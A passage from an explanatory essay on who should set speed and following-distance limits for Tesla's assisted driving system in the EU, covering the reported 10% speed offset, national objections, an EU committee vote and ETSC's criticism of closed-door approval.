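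The main difficulty is therefore deciding who sets the limits. Makers know the most about their cars, but they also want to please the people who buy them. The evaluators in a preference study don't represent anyone. Public authorities have the best claim, but in practice they may negotiate the limits with makers. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, the 10% speed offset was a compromise between Tesla and Germany. Sweden had asked for no offset at all, and France has said that it won't authorise the system as it stands.

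A committee of national vehicle experts may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that the committee meets behind closed doors and gives outside groups no formal opportunity to ask questions or state their position. It adds that approval would oblige the European Commission to start adapting the general rules for assisted driving, so one company's exemption could shape what every carmaker may offer.

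Even someone who thinks a 10% margin is harmless could reasonably raise this objection. Authorities set speed limits for everyone who uses a street, including people on foot, and a margin above them benefits mainly the people in the car. Many countries have no precise figure for merging and following distances, so whoever writes the first one will have to decide how much braking other drivers should have to accept.
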